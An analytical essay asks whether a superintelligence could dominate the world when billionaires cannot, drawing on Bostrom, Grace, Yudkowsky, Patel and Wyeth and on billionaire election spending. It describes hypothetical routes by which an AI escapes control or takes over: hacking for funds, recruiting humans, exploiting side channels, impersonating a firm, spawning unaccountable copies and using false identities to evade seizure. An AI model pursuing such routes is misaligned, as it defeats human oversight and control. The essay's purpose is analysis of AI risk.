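# Superintelligence and wealth compared as sources of advantage

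## The comparison between a very smart agent and a very rich one

A superintelligence is a hypothetical machine that outthinks humans at nearly everything, and people have long argued about whether one could take control of the world. Doubters often compare it to a very rich person. They ask why a superintelligence could take over the world if nobody with hundreds of billions of dollars can. Money, like intelligence, is generally useful, yet the very rich still answer to courts and live under governments they dislike. The usual reply is that money is a poor stand-in for intelligence, because a smart enough agent can earn money and also find ways to reach its goals that money cannot buy.

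The comparison appears in essays, a book and forum comments, often as a passing remark, and people mean different things by it. It has no founding text and isn't tied to a debate between two named opponents.

### The terms

Intelligence here means the ability to work out which actions will achieve a goal, across many kinds of problems. It does not include the money, machinery, staff or legal permission those actions may require. For example, a prisoner may know how to win an election but be legally barred from running.

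The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as one that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", as quoted in Wikipedia's *Superintelligence*. This definition covers only thinking, so a machine could meet it while owning nothing. A superintelligence also would not necessarily win every contest. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2016 glossary entry *Superintelligent* counts a machine as superintelligent if, in each cognitive domain, it is far better than all humans or, where nobody can do better, optimal. He gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where a superintelligence plays perfectly but still cannot beat a human who does the same.

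Wealth consists of claims on goods, services and assets that other people and institutions will honour. Power is the ability to bring about what one wants, and wealth and intelligence may both be sources of it.

Bostrom's term for being able to take over the world is "decisive strategic advantage". An actor has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). An online reading group on Bostrom's book looked for historical cases and found that the bar is very high. In the group's discussion thread, *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), one participant proposed the American monopoly on atomic bombs in 1945. If the United States had attacked Soviet cities at once and kept building bombs, it might have dominated everyone. Another participant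 doubted this, because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, its army and most of its industry in 1941 and 1942. Grace found the scenario plausible but noted that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group would have had a hard time doing the same. A billionaire or a newly built machine would also start out as only a small fraction of the world.

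### Three forms of the comparison

The sceptic takes the comparison to its extreme and argues that because great wealth has limits, great intelligence will too. The closest written argument is in Grace (2022). *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists gaps in the argument that advanced AI threatens human survival. Grace grants that intelligence helps an agent gain power, but so do money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty, and she knows of no reason why an advantage in intelligence should eventually beat an advantage in all the others. She also rewrites the case for AI risk with the word "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals that differ from those of humanity at large, and they can do things far beyond any individual. The rewritten argument should therefore imply that corporations will seize the future, which hardly anybody believes.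 Grace allows that corporations may be harmless because they consist of humans, or because they may not be smart or coherent enough, but she objects that the argument about AI then has to mention those reasons and usually doesn't. I think a corporation is closer to a superintelligence than a billionaire is, because it pools the thinking of thousands of people, and this makes her version harder to dismiss than the one about rich individuals.

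The enabling form of the comparison supports the opposite conclusion. Wealth falls short of domination, but it already buys lobbyists, newspapers, laboratories and loyal staff. An agent that could get money would have all of these in addition to whatever its intelligence gained without money. A reader's comment at Understanding AI suggests that an AI that levelled off around human ability, but ran perhaps hundreds of times faster and never tired, could find some money and then pay or persuade people to do physical work for it. A participant in *Superintelligence 8 cognitive superpowers*, the reading group's next thread, suggested a longer chain, in which the AI raises funds through hacking or ordinary business, then uses them and merely human powers of persuasion to recruit AI researchers who help it improve.

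Grace's 2014 thread started from an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant thought this far too strict, since controlling a well-chosen part of the world, such as its main armies, might be enough, and a project could steal resources as well as earn them. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that even a 10,000-fold rise would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with robbing the world. His objection is to the weakest step in the enabling form, the one from a great deal of influence to a decisive strategic advantage. Influence well short of that could still do great harm. Carvalho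 (2025), at the University of Oxford, describes a tail risk (an unlikely but severe outcome) in which AI of merely human level concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, though he presents this as a scenario, not a forecast.

The growth form of the comparison is about whether intelligence compounds the way invested money does, a question Grace put to the reading group in 2014. Compounding alone doesn't widen a relative lead. If two economies grow at the same exponential rate and one starts eight times larger, it stays eight times larger, as Forethought illustrates with the United States and Britain. The lead widens only if the growth rate rises with size, and then a leader might end up with nearly all of world output without attacking anyone.

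A small holder can also overtake a large one by owning a better kind of asset. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) gives the example of industrialists, who started with much less than landowners but quickly passed them, because factories earned more than land and were far easier to multiply. It predicts that AI will create new forms of capital with the same edge over today's. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, a forum essay, argues instead that in most situations power grows roughly in proportion to the power one already has, which favours whoever is ahead now. Grace separates two claims that are often confused in this debate. The first is that if Charlotte has more control over the world than David today, she will have a still larger share tomorrow. The second is that if Charlotte is merely smarter than David, her share will grow even though he controls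 more at the start. Fortunes offer some support for the first claim, but a machine that starts with nothing could take over only if the second is true.

### The limiting form as an argument

Set out in steps, the sceptic's reasoning goes like this:

1. Wealth is a general-purpose resource, which its owner can turn to almost any end.
2. Extreme wealth does not yield domination of the world.
3. Intelligence resembles wealth in the relevant respects.
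4. So extreme intelligence does not yield domination of the world.

Premises 1 and 2 are about money, and the section "Wealth as power that others must honour" tests them. The argument depends mostly on premise 3, where the phrase "relevant respects" obscures a difficulty. Which respects are relevant depends on why the rich fail to dominate, and premise 2 doesn't include a reason.

One possible reason the rich fail is that a fortune works only while banks, courts and police cooperate. The comparison is then weak, because making a plan needs nobody's consent, although carrying it out often does. "Whether intelligence already means power" discusses this gap between planning and acting. Another possibility is that no amount of money can achieve some aims, in which case more thinking might not achieve them either; "When intelligence finds a path and when none exists" covers this. Or the rich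 may fail because everyone else together has more and would resist, which is a problem for any would-be ruler, smart or rich. "How far skill makes up for fewer resources" discusses how much of that disadvantage ability can overcome, and "What human lives and societies show" covers the record of clever people and clever societies.

The comparison also depends on quantity. A fortune of a few hundred billion dollars is well under one per cent of what the world produces in a year, so the fact that billionaires do not rule the world shows little about what an agent with half of its resources could do. Similarly, Grace observes that AI systems with slightly more combined ability than the mathematician John von Neumann probably could not take over the world, while systems as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could. The sceptic's argument requires the AI to have a similarly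 small share of the world's total capability, as well as the same kind of advantage as a billionaire. Whether its share would be that small depends largely on how intelligence grows, which the section "Whether intelligence grows as invested money does" covers.

People who reject premise 3 often prefer an analogy with humans and other animals. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short piece with the same title as his later book, wrote that humanity owes its position to its brains rather than to strong muscles or sharp teeth. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* describes the resulting worry that humans would be the cognitively weaker species beside a superintelligence. The animal analogy leaves out the laws, banks and police force that a billionaire shares with his neighbours, because humans and chimpanzees have no such institutions in common. A new AI would start out inside human institutions,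 as the billionaire does, but might not need them for as long as he does, and neither analogy settles how long it would need them.

### The billionaire who will not give

Billionaires also appear in this literature in an argument that is easy to confuse with the sceptic's. Some optimists say that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) replies that having a great deal does not make an agent willing to give away a little. His example is Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, who has a fortune of $170 billion but does not send $77 to everyone who asks. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with collectors and left a gap for Earth would give up that fraction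 of the Sun's energy. The same fraction of Arnault's fortune is $77.

Yudkowsky argues that the possibility of trade is no reason for optimism. Arnault would pay $77 for a cookie only if he valued it at more than $77 and could not get one for less elsewhere. Similarly, to keep its sunlight, Earth would have to offer the superintelligence something worth more to it than whatever it could make from that sunlight itself.

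Yudkowsky calls this analogy narrow, and it is. Arnault could easily spend $77 on a stranger, and the example depends entirely on his not wanting to. It also assumes a machine that already controls the Sun's output, which a sceptic who holds the limiting form denies, so it is not evidence against that view. A reader could consistently accept both, believing that a superintelligence may never get that far but would keep the sunlight if it did.

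The difference between wanting and being able also matters for premise 2. Grace remarks that for almost any human goal, trying to take over the universe would be an absurdly wasteful way to pursue it. If so, most billionaires have never tried to rule the world, and the fact that they don't rule it is weaker evidence that they can't than it first appears.

### The debate from 2007 to 2026

Yudkowsky published *The Power of Intelligence* in 2007. He and the economist Robin Hanson then argued over how fast a machine might pull ahead, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute collected their exchanges in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Bostrom's remarks on brains and muscles came in 2009 and his book *Superintelligence* in 2014, the year of Grace's reading group. Grace's list of counterarguments followed in August 2022. Some time after ChatGPT's release that November, Richard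 Hanania argued for diminishing returns to intelligence in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*. The essay on capital ownership and Yudkowsky's on sunlight both appeared in 2024, and Carvalho and Forethought turned to economic concentration and growth in 2025. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected to that conflation, which runs through much of this writing.

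## Whether intelligence already means power

The definition of intelligence can decide the comparison before anyone looks at the facts. If intelligence is the ability to get what one wants, then a superintelligence gets what it wants by definition, and a sceptic who compares it to a billionaire contradicts himself. If intelligence is instead whatever lets people solve hard puzzles, the sceptic wins just as easily, because the best puzzle-solvers alive plainly don't rule the world. People can easily switch between these definitions without noticing.

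### Patel's argument about Stalin

Patel ran into the problem when someone asked him what intelligence is. He answered that it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The questioner asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel's argument from there runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains.
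2. Rulers of powerful states have more of this ability than anyone else, and Stalin had the most of all.
3. So Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.
4. Hardly anyone means that by intelligence, so the definition in step 1 really describes power.
5. On a narrower definition, such as skill at handling abstract concepts and rotating shapes, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent.
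6. So an AI that gets better at technical work such as coding does not gain power to match.

Step 2 is doubtful because it counts Stalin's position as part of his ability. He could move armies because millions of people carried out his orders. If he had lost his post in 1930, he would have kept his skills but could no longer have achieved most of his goals. The wide range of domains is also misleading, because a dictator who gets results in farming, steel and music gets them all by giving orders.

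Patel suggests that extreme power might correlate even less with abstract skill than with height, and remarks that physicists are not running the world, but he offers no figures. One reader of *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president, and pointed out that intelligence can contribute strongly to power even if other traits also matter. Height, for example, helps a great deal in basketball, even though the tallest man alive is not the best player.

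In step 6, Patel describes only how AI systems currently improve, which is by training on particular tasks that people will pay for. He accepts that an AI could seek power, and that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would by definition also be better than humans at persuasion and negotiation. A reader who replied to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum imagined an AI with a great physicist's understanding and Trump's feel for people, running as thousands of cooperating copies. Patel traces power mainly to authority and trust, a claim that "What human lives and societies show" compares with the historical record.

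### Scoring an agent over many environments

Patel's answer to his questioner was close to a well-known definition from AI research. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed psychologists' definitions and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." One of those definitions, Robert Sternberg's, is skill in attaining whatever you want in life within your own sociocultural context. Patel's objection works well against Sternberg's definition, which judges people only in the situation they happen to be in, but much less well against the formula Legg and Hutter built from their sentence.

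The formula treats an agent as a rule for choosing the next action, given everything that has happened so far. Everything outside the agent is its environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is the dollar the player wins or fails to win. An agent's score is

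$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, which is at most 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the score, so a 10-bit description gives a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit description gives about one in a million. The agent's score is the sum of reward times weight over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Simple environments weigh more because Legg and Hutter want to favour agents that follow Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

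In this framework, Stalin's office belongs to the environment, and only his way of choosing actions belongs to the agent. Scoring him would require testing that way of choosing in the Kremlin, a prison camp, a chess tournament, the coin game and endless other situations. A good position helps whoever occupies it, and Legg and Hutter describe the extreme case, a very complicated environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. An agent acting at random does as well there as a brilliant one, so that environment cannot make either score higher than the other.

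By the same reasoning, narrow talent scores low. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess superbly, could do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked, because that program can learn something in almost any environment. A ruler whose talents worked only in the Moscow politics of the 1920s would have the same weakness as Deep Blue.

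Legg and Hutter also separate intelligence from luck. In their example, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and points to each in turn, asking "Yes or no?" Whoever answers "yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth round a sensible player has learned to answer "yes", but on that round the man shoots anyone who does. A dim player who never noticed the pattern might answer "no" and live. Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the intelligent answer, because it is the action most likely to succeed given what the player knows. Stalin's career happened only once, so it is poor evidence of how well his choices would have worked on average.

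However, nobody can use the formula to rank Stalin against a physicist. No program can compute K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes a practical test hard to build. Legg and Hutter don't know how well a typical human would score, since much of the brain is specialised for processing information from human senses. Their weights are also controversial. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weights. The reply to Patel doesn't depend on that appeal, because any weighting that spreads the score over enough different situations would distinguish the ruler's own ability from the power of his office.

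The formula also gives little support to the fear of a takeover. The real world is only one environment, and presumably a very complicated one, so it has a tiny weight in the score. An agent could in principle score very highly and still do badly here. Even AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, can collect only the rewards that its environment makes available, so it could not leave a locked cell if none of its actions opened the door.

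Legg and Hutter also ignore the resources an agent uses, so they would accept an absurdly large table of ready-made answers as intelligent if it performed well. In *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (October 2008), Yudkowsky instead proposed dividing a system's optimisation power, roughly its ability to steer events towards its goals, by the resources it needs or by the optimisation that already went into making it. His follow-up, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's similar definition of intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time.

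This measure keeps wealth and intelligence separate. A candidate who wins an election with a million dollars shows more intelligence than one who needs a billion to win it, and giving the second candidate another billion would not make them smarter. It is less clear how to combine dollars, a famous surname and hours of thought into a single unit.

### Charisma, guns and money

Yudkowsky's *The Power of Intelligence* attacks the narrow definition of intelligence. He complains that many people associate the word with book-learning, and picture a chess grandmaster who can't get a date or a professor who couldn't survive outside a university. They object that success also takes charisma, that intelligence is no match for a gun, or that an AI would have no money. He answers that charisma comes from the brain and that humans invented both guns and money. Like Bostrom two years later, he attributes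 humanity's position to its brains, and he adds that nobody looking at the soft fingers of human ancestors would have predicted steel or nuclear weapons.

He is right that charm comes largely from the brain, which is a good reason to count social skill as intelligence. But a person's effect on a crowd also depends on looks, fame and what the crowd already believes. And even if social skill is a form of intelligence, a machine with great technical skill would not necessarily have it, so his argument doesn't refute Patel's point about AI systems trained for coding.

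The essay is less convincing about how one new machine would get money. Humans invented money together, over a very long time. A commenter on Patel's post observed that a single human on the savannah isn't very powerful, but thought a single AI would amount to a group because it can copy itself. Yudkowsky comes close to pointing out another gap when he says that bees won't sell honey for an electronic payment. Money exists only for those who believe in it, so a newcomer gets some only if the people who hold it agree to hand it over. The first humans also had no rivals who understood what they were doing, whereas a machine would start out among people who could watch it and switch it off.

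In one respect, though, the machine's task is easier than the one the species faced. It could earn wages in an economy where strangers already pay each other for work, which is much easier than having to invent money first. A new agent may well be able to get rich, but the history of the species doesn't prove it. "Buying intelligence with money and earning money with intelligence" covers the evidence that does bear on this question.

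### Two kinds of intelligence in the argument for AI risk

Müller and Cannon (2021) raise a related complaint about double meanings in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, which reconstructs the standard argument that AI threatens human survival. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

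Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. They associate the loss of control with general intelligence, which is like human intelligence and includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. They think the orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding the means to a given goal. If the two premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow.

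They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general keeps asking what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. A chess program that knows only the board is harmless. To become dangerous, it would have to think about its power supply and its human opponents, as a general would. They then imagine a vastly improved Go program that realises it cannot win if it is off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They ask why a program that can see this could not also see that some things are more important than winning at Go.

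The mathematician Olle Häggström disagreed. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Looking at the wider situation is useful for almost any goal, so a machine would do it to serve the goal it already has. It could also reflect on that goal, but it would need a standard to judge by, and its standard is its current goal. If a machine built to maximise paperclips considers protecting ecosystems instead, it will choose whichever option leads to more paperclips, which will usually be to carry on as before. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as a stronger AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the machine changes its goal.

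He also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from concluding that it is true. A highly intelligent machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and it will conclude that it isn't. The Go program can consider whether killing everyone would be bad, but if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go" to the program, it will conclude that it wouldn't be.

Häggström concedes that his reply could fail if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn and would feel compelled to act on. He is sceptical of this but admits that part of his defence is slightly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. Müller and Cannon allow that they may be wrong, and that highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage anyway.

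Häggström has the stronger argument, because Müller and Cannon need a machine's reflection on its goals to change those goals, and they give little reason to expect that it would. But his reply is open to Patel's objection. He argues that enough instrumental intelligence is just what a paperclip maximiser needs, since "achieving goals is exactly what instrumental intelligence is defined to be good at". A machine could be good at choosing means to an end, as this definition requires, even if there were no means of turning the world into paperclips, or if it lacked the factories and the freedom to use one.

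### A prisoner, an heir and a politician

Three examples illustrate how the definitions differ: a genius in prison, a dull man who inherited a fortune, and a skilled politician with average test scores.

| What counts as intelligence | Genius in prison | Dull heir | Politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in one's actual position | Low | High | High |
| Skill with abstract problems | High | Low | Average |
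| Legg and Hutter's score | High | Low | Unclear |
| Results for the resources used | High, if she can act at all | Low | High |

Judging intelligence by success alone gives the wrong answer for prisoners and heirs, because neither imprisonment nor inheritance changes how intelligent someone is. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* gives the fictional example of Paul Atreides, the hero of *Dune*, who passes a genetic test to get access to his family's atomic weapons, which other people used their intelligence to create.

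The politician is a harder case. She can guess what a room full of people wants to hear and which of her rivals will keep a bargain. This counts as intelligence because she is working out which actions will achieve a goal, even though an abstract reasoning test wouldn't measure it. Legg and Hutter's formula might not capture most of it either. An environment full of voters takes a far longer program to describe than a coin game, so her skill could add as little to her score as chess adds to Deep Blue's. Some of her success comes from her party's nomination and the trust voters already place in her, rather than from skill.

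The three differ in their ability to find good plans and their ability to carry them out. The prisoner can find good plans but can't carry out most of them. The heir could carry out many plans, partly because his bank acts on his signature ("Wealth as power that others must honour" examines this kind of power), but he rarely thinks of a good one. The politician can do both within politics. From here on, "intelligence" means only the ability to find good plans.

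Finding a new option can also increase what an agent is able to do. If a prisoner finds a ground for appeal that her lawyers overlooked, she may be released and able to carry out the rest of her plans. Anyone who predicts that a superintelligence would take over the world therefore has to show that some sequence of actions leads to a takeover, that the superintelligence would find it, and that it could take the first step from its starting position.

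## Wealth as power that others must honour

The dull heir can carry out his plans because his bank acts on his signature, and most of a large fortune likewise depends on others honouring the owner's claims. The money in an account is a bank's promise to pay. A share is an entry in a register that a company uses to determine whose votes to count and whom to pay, and a contract has value because a court will enforce it. Even the owner of a house relies on courts and police to remove anyone who moves in uninvited.

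One reader of John Wentworth's essay *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* said that in ten minutes he could work out how much money he had available to within one per cent, and that millions of businesses and thousands of banks would give him goods, services or bonds for it. He said he could get no similar confirmation of what he knew.

Some claims are easier to use than others. Patrick Collison has much of his fortune in shares of Stripe, the payments company. Because Stripe is private, he can't quickly sell them to pay a large tax bill, as Ynetnews' *The 'Avengers' won* points out. A headline figure for someone's wealth is therefore an estimate of what buyers would pay, and an owner who had to sell everything at once might get much less.

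The sceptic's first premise, that an owner can use wealth for almost any purpose, holds only when other people will accept the money and someone can supply what the owner wants.

### Keyholder power

*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, published by Cole Wyeth on 23 February 2025, gives the fullest account of this kind of power in the debate. Wyeth is a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, and his advisers include Marcus Hutter, who helped devise the formula for scoring an agent over many environments. Wyeth describes the essay as an interesting idea that is "probably already in the air".

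Wyeth argues that people gain power partly by reshaping the world until it is "full of locks to which you are the key". A billionaire's accounts and companies respond to his passwords, fingerprints and identity documents, which are useful only because somebody set up a system that recognises them. Wyeth calls this "keyholder" power. He also finds it in the manners that aristocrats learn as children and other aristocrats recognise, and in fantasy novels, where Aragorn gets to rule mainly because he is the rightful heir.

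When keyholder power requires knowledge, it is usually knowledge like a random password, which nobody can work out from anything else, so a genius has little advantage in guessing it. If a password contains 80 random bits, a machine that makes a trillion guesses a second would need about 19,000 years on average to find it. A thief would do better to look for a flaw in the software, or to ring the help desk and pretend to be the owner.

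In computer security, "privilege escalation" means gaining access or authority that one was not granted, as when a guest user finds a way to act as the system's administrator. Wyeth applies the term to society. He suggests that if keyholder power is privilege, then intelligence is the inborn ability to escalate it, particularly through "side channels", routes that the designers never meant to leave open. Clever people also gain privileges in ways that everyone approves of, such as passing an exam or selling a good product, but then somebody has to agree to grant the privilege.

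Political office is keyholder power too. Wentworth's essay starts from the observation that people generally do what the president of the United States orders. A commenter objected that Barack Obama ordered the Guantánamo prison closed but it stayed open, and that Donald Trump could not simply approve a Covid vaccine before it had been tested enough. The office comes with certain powers, and a president who wants to do more than those allow has to persuade people or find a way round them.

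Wyeth suspects that an agent far more intelligent than everyone around it could make very sudden jumps in power. His example, which he calls speculative, is a superintelligence that invents nanotechnology and covers the planet with solar panels and computing hardware. But he isn't sure that any individual has made a jump that large and fast since humans began to allocate resources by privilege. He considers the rise of humans over other animals an imperfect precedent, because keyholder power hardly existed before humans created it. Escalation may also get harder, he adds, as people put more of the world behind better locks.

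The historical doubt is weaker than it looks, because every would-be usurper so far has been human and has faced rivals of roughly similar intelligence. The doubt about locks is more serious, though it depends on how good the locks are. One commenter compared the idea to capability-based security, in which programs hold keys they can share but not forge, and added that hardly anything in the physical world is unforgeable.

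Wyeth thinks experience may mislead both sides of this debate. World leaders know keyholder power well and rarely see anyone bypass it, so they may underestimate what a vastly smarter agent could do. The people who worry most about superintelligence are often self-taught outsiders and may not take keyholder power seriously enough.

### Elections that money did not win

Rich people often want votes, and they can't legally buy them. They can buy advertising, staff and travel, and hope that votes follow.

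Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, spent more than $1 billion of his own money in about 100 days on the 2020 Democratic presidential primaries and employed roughly 2,400 people, Siegel and Kim reported for ABC News. He won 55 delegates, at roughly $18 million each, and came first only in American Samoa. According to Issue One's *6 numbers to know from the newest 2020 presidential campaign finance filings* (2020), he accounted for about half of all spending by the Democratic candidates through the end of March.

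Elon Musk had a similar disappointment in April 2025, when the candidate he had spent almost $25 million backing lost an election for the Wisconsin Supreme Court (Riccardi and Beaumont, 2025, *Elon Musk defeated in Wisconsin Supreme Court race*). The winner, Susan Crawford, was ahead by 10 points, WisPolitics reported. Musk also paid $100 each to voters who signed a petition against "activist judges" and gave three of them $1 million each. PBS Wisconsin carried an estimate that this effort cost $30.3 million, on top of the $114.2 million spent by all sides on more usual campaigning.

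Musk's opponents also had wealthy donors, however. Bauer (2025) reported for the Associated Press that the financier George Soros was among the billionaires whose money went into the race. When rich people fund both sides, much of their spending may cancel out, and a defeat then shows little about what the same sum would do unopposed.

It is usually hard to tell how many votes a campaign's money wins. Donors prefer candidates who already look likely to win, so a well-funded winner might have won anyway. A billionaire's self-funded campaign avoids that problem, because the money doesn't depend on his popularity, but he may be a weak candidate who could not have raised it from anyone else.

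Tom Steyer, a former hedge-fund manager, spent $216 million of his own money running for governor of California in 2026, a state record for self-funding. His support in a Berkeley poll rose from 1% shortly before he entered the race to 19% shortly before the primary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Tom Steyer's $216-million gubernatorial bid failed* (2026). On this rough comparison, his money probably helped a good deal, since few candidates gain that much support without publicity. But with the count unfinished, he had about 1.9 million of 9 million votes, some 200,000 too few for a place in the final round.

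During those months, companies such as Chevron and Meta also spent heavily against Steyer. Weigel (2026), in *Why Democrats rejected 'class traitor' Steyer in California*, adds that many Democrats feared a final round between two Republicans and rallied behind Xavier Becerra once he looked like the strongest Democrat.

Sheri Sadler, who has bought advertising for several rich candidates, including Steyer, offered another explanation, which she called a gut feeling. She thinks voters who see too many advertisements come to feel that the candidate is trying to buy their affection. If she is right, spending can reduce a candidate's support, and a candidate with ten times as much money might do no better.

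A superintelligence that needed votes would meet the same refusal. It could presumably write better advertisements than Steyer's consultants, but it would also face distrust because of its intelligence. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* argues that voters often don't want a brilliant schemer as their leader, because they find it easier to check that a plainly principled person will serve their interests. A reputation for outthinking everybody could therefore hurt a superintelligence, as Steyer's fortune hurt him. This limit applies only while the superintelligence needs people's consent and they know who they are dealing with.

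### The defeat of California's billionaire tax

A campaign in the same state a few months later hid its donors better and got most of what it wanted. Proposition 40, on California's November 2026 ballot, would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of the state's billionaires, mostly to pay for healthcare. Voters rejected it by 52.8% to 47.2%. Billionaires had put $378 million into defeating it, while its supporters raised $33.5 million, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026).

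The union behind the tax expected it to raise about $100 billion. Opponents spent less than half of one per cent of that trying to avoid paying it. The Los Angeles Times' *Ballot measure spending tops $1 billion in California November election* (2026) reported that Sergey Brin, the Google co-founder, gave more than $130 million. Estimates put his fortune at about $260 billion.

The donors kept out of sight because, according to internal documents described by Ynetnews, the organisers recognised that Californians had little sympathy for the very rich. Their advertisements instead featured emergency workers, employees and local organisations, and they made some videos look like ordinary posts for a Democratic audience. Voters who would have resented an appeal from a billionaire may not have noticed that the advertisements came from one.

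The donors also won a ban on future state taxes on people's financial assets. Voters narrowly approved the ban as Proposition 42, and state lawmakers can't override it, as WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* explains. The donors had used their wealth to strengthen the legal protection on which wealth depends. A companion measure they also wanted, Proposition 41, failed.

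It is uncertain how much of this was due to the money. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the tax from early on, and so did the state's largest teachers' union. But the tax would have passed if about 3 in every 100 voters had switched sides, and an 11-to-1 spending advantage might plausibly have moved that many. Rick Hasen, a campaign-finance scholar at UCLA, warned against drawing conclusions about ballot spending in general from a measure aimed at the richest people in the state.

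There is some evidence that the advertisements changed opinions. Labour groups defending Proposition 3, a different tax on high earners, had expected little trouble, but its support fell while the campaign against the billionaire tax was on the air. They spent $80 million to rescue it, and it passed.

However, "spending does not translate directly into votes," as the political scientist Kimberly Nalder said, and California's 2022 ballot measures are an example. Gambling companies and Native American tribes each backed a measure to expand sports betting, and the campaigns together raised more than half a billion dollars. The companies spent nearly $170 million on Proposition 27, which had only 16% of the vote when the Los Angeles Times published *Money for nothing and other tales of how California propositions fared* (2022). The tribes' Proposition 26 was losing by 70% to 30%. The campaign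 for a measure to fund music and arts teaching raised just $10.7 million, yet that measure was far ahead.

These cases suggest that money is better at stopping a proposal than at getting one adopted. The tribes failed to pass their own measure, but they and their allies ran a $245 million campaign against the companies' measure and beat it easily. An opponent only has to raise enough doubt for people to keep things as they are. One exception was Proposition 38 in 2026, an $8.4 billion bond for medical research, which passed after the billionaire Gary Michelson gave $68 million to support it. Critics say its wording steers more than $4 billion to an institute he co-founded.

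None of these donors came close to ruling California, let alone the world. But even if the sceptic's second premise is right and extreme wealth doesn't yield domination, it could still yield a great deal of influence. An agent that wanted only to stop people from regulating it would have an easier task than Steyer or Bloomberg, and might need no more than these donors had.

### Seizure by the state

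A person with few political allies can lose a fortune much faster than he made it. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when police arrested him in October 2003. He spent ten years in prison, and the state-owned firm Rosneft ended up with most of his oil company, Yukos. A government can also restrain an owner without taking his property. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the payments company that Jack Ma founded, two days before trading was due to start.

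Paul Christiano had this weakness in mind when he said in Grace's 2014 thread that a dominant firm was more likely to be robbed by force than to rob the world. His reason was that AI looked better suited to production than to war, which also requires large investments in soldiers and equipment.

He made an exception for rapid, unexpected change. He wrote that in the world of 2014, a sophisticated enough AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict because nobody was prepared for one, but he would be surprised if that were still true by the time human-level AI looked plausible. He added that people might suddenly change their minds about which resources matter. If the ability to do AI research became the most valuable thing in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. Others would have time to react to a slow change of this kind, and he thought an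 abrupt, unforeseen one was fairly unlikely, though worth considering.

The participant who had raised the possibility of theft replied that a thief need not take a company's property if it can become the company. It could take over the name, signature, brand and bank account by which others recognise the firm, which in Wyeth's terms would be copying the keys. It could also create altered, legally separate copies of itself, so that nobody could hold the original responsible for what they did. It could try to stop its opponents from working together, as the Italian mafia did by running legitimate businesses while controlling part of the police.

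False identities and copied signatures protect against some kinds of seizure more than others. If a court freezes an account held under one identity, an agent with a thousand identities can still use the other 999. But each identity works only while banks and officials accept it, and discovery of the fraud could make them suspicious of all the others at once. Copied signatures also do not protect a factory or a data centre, because police can enter it regardless of whose name is on the deeds.

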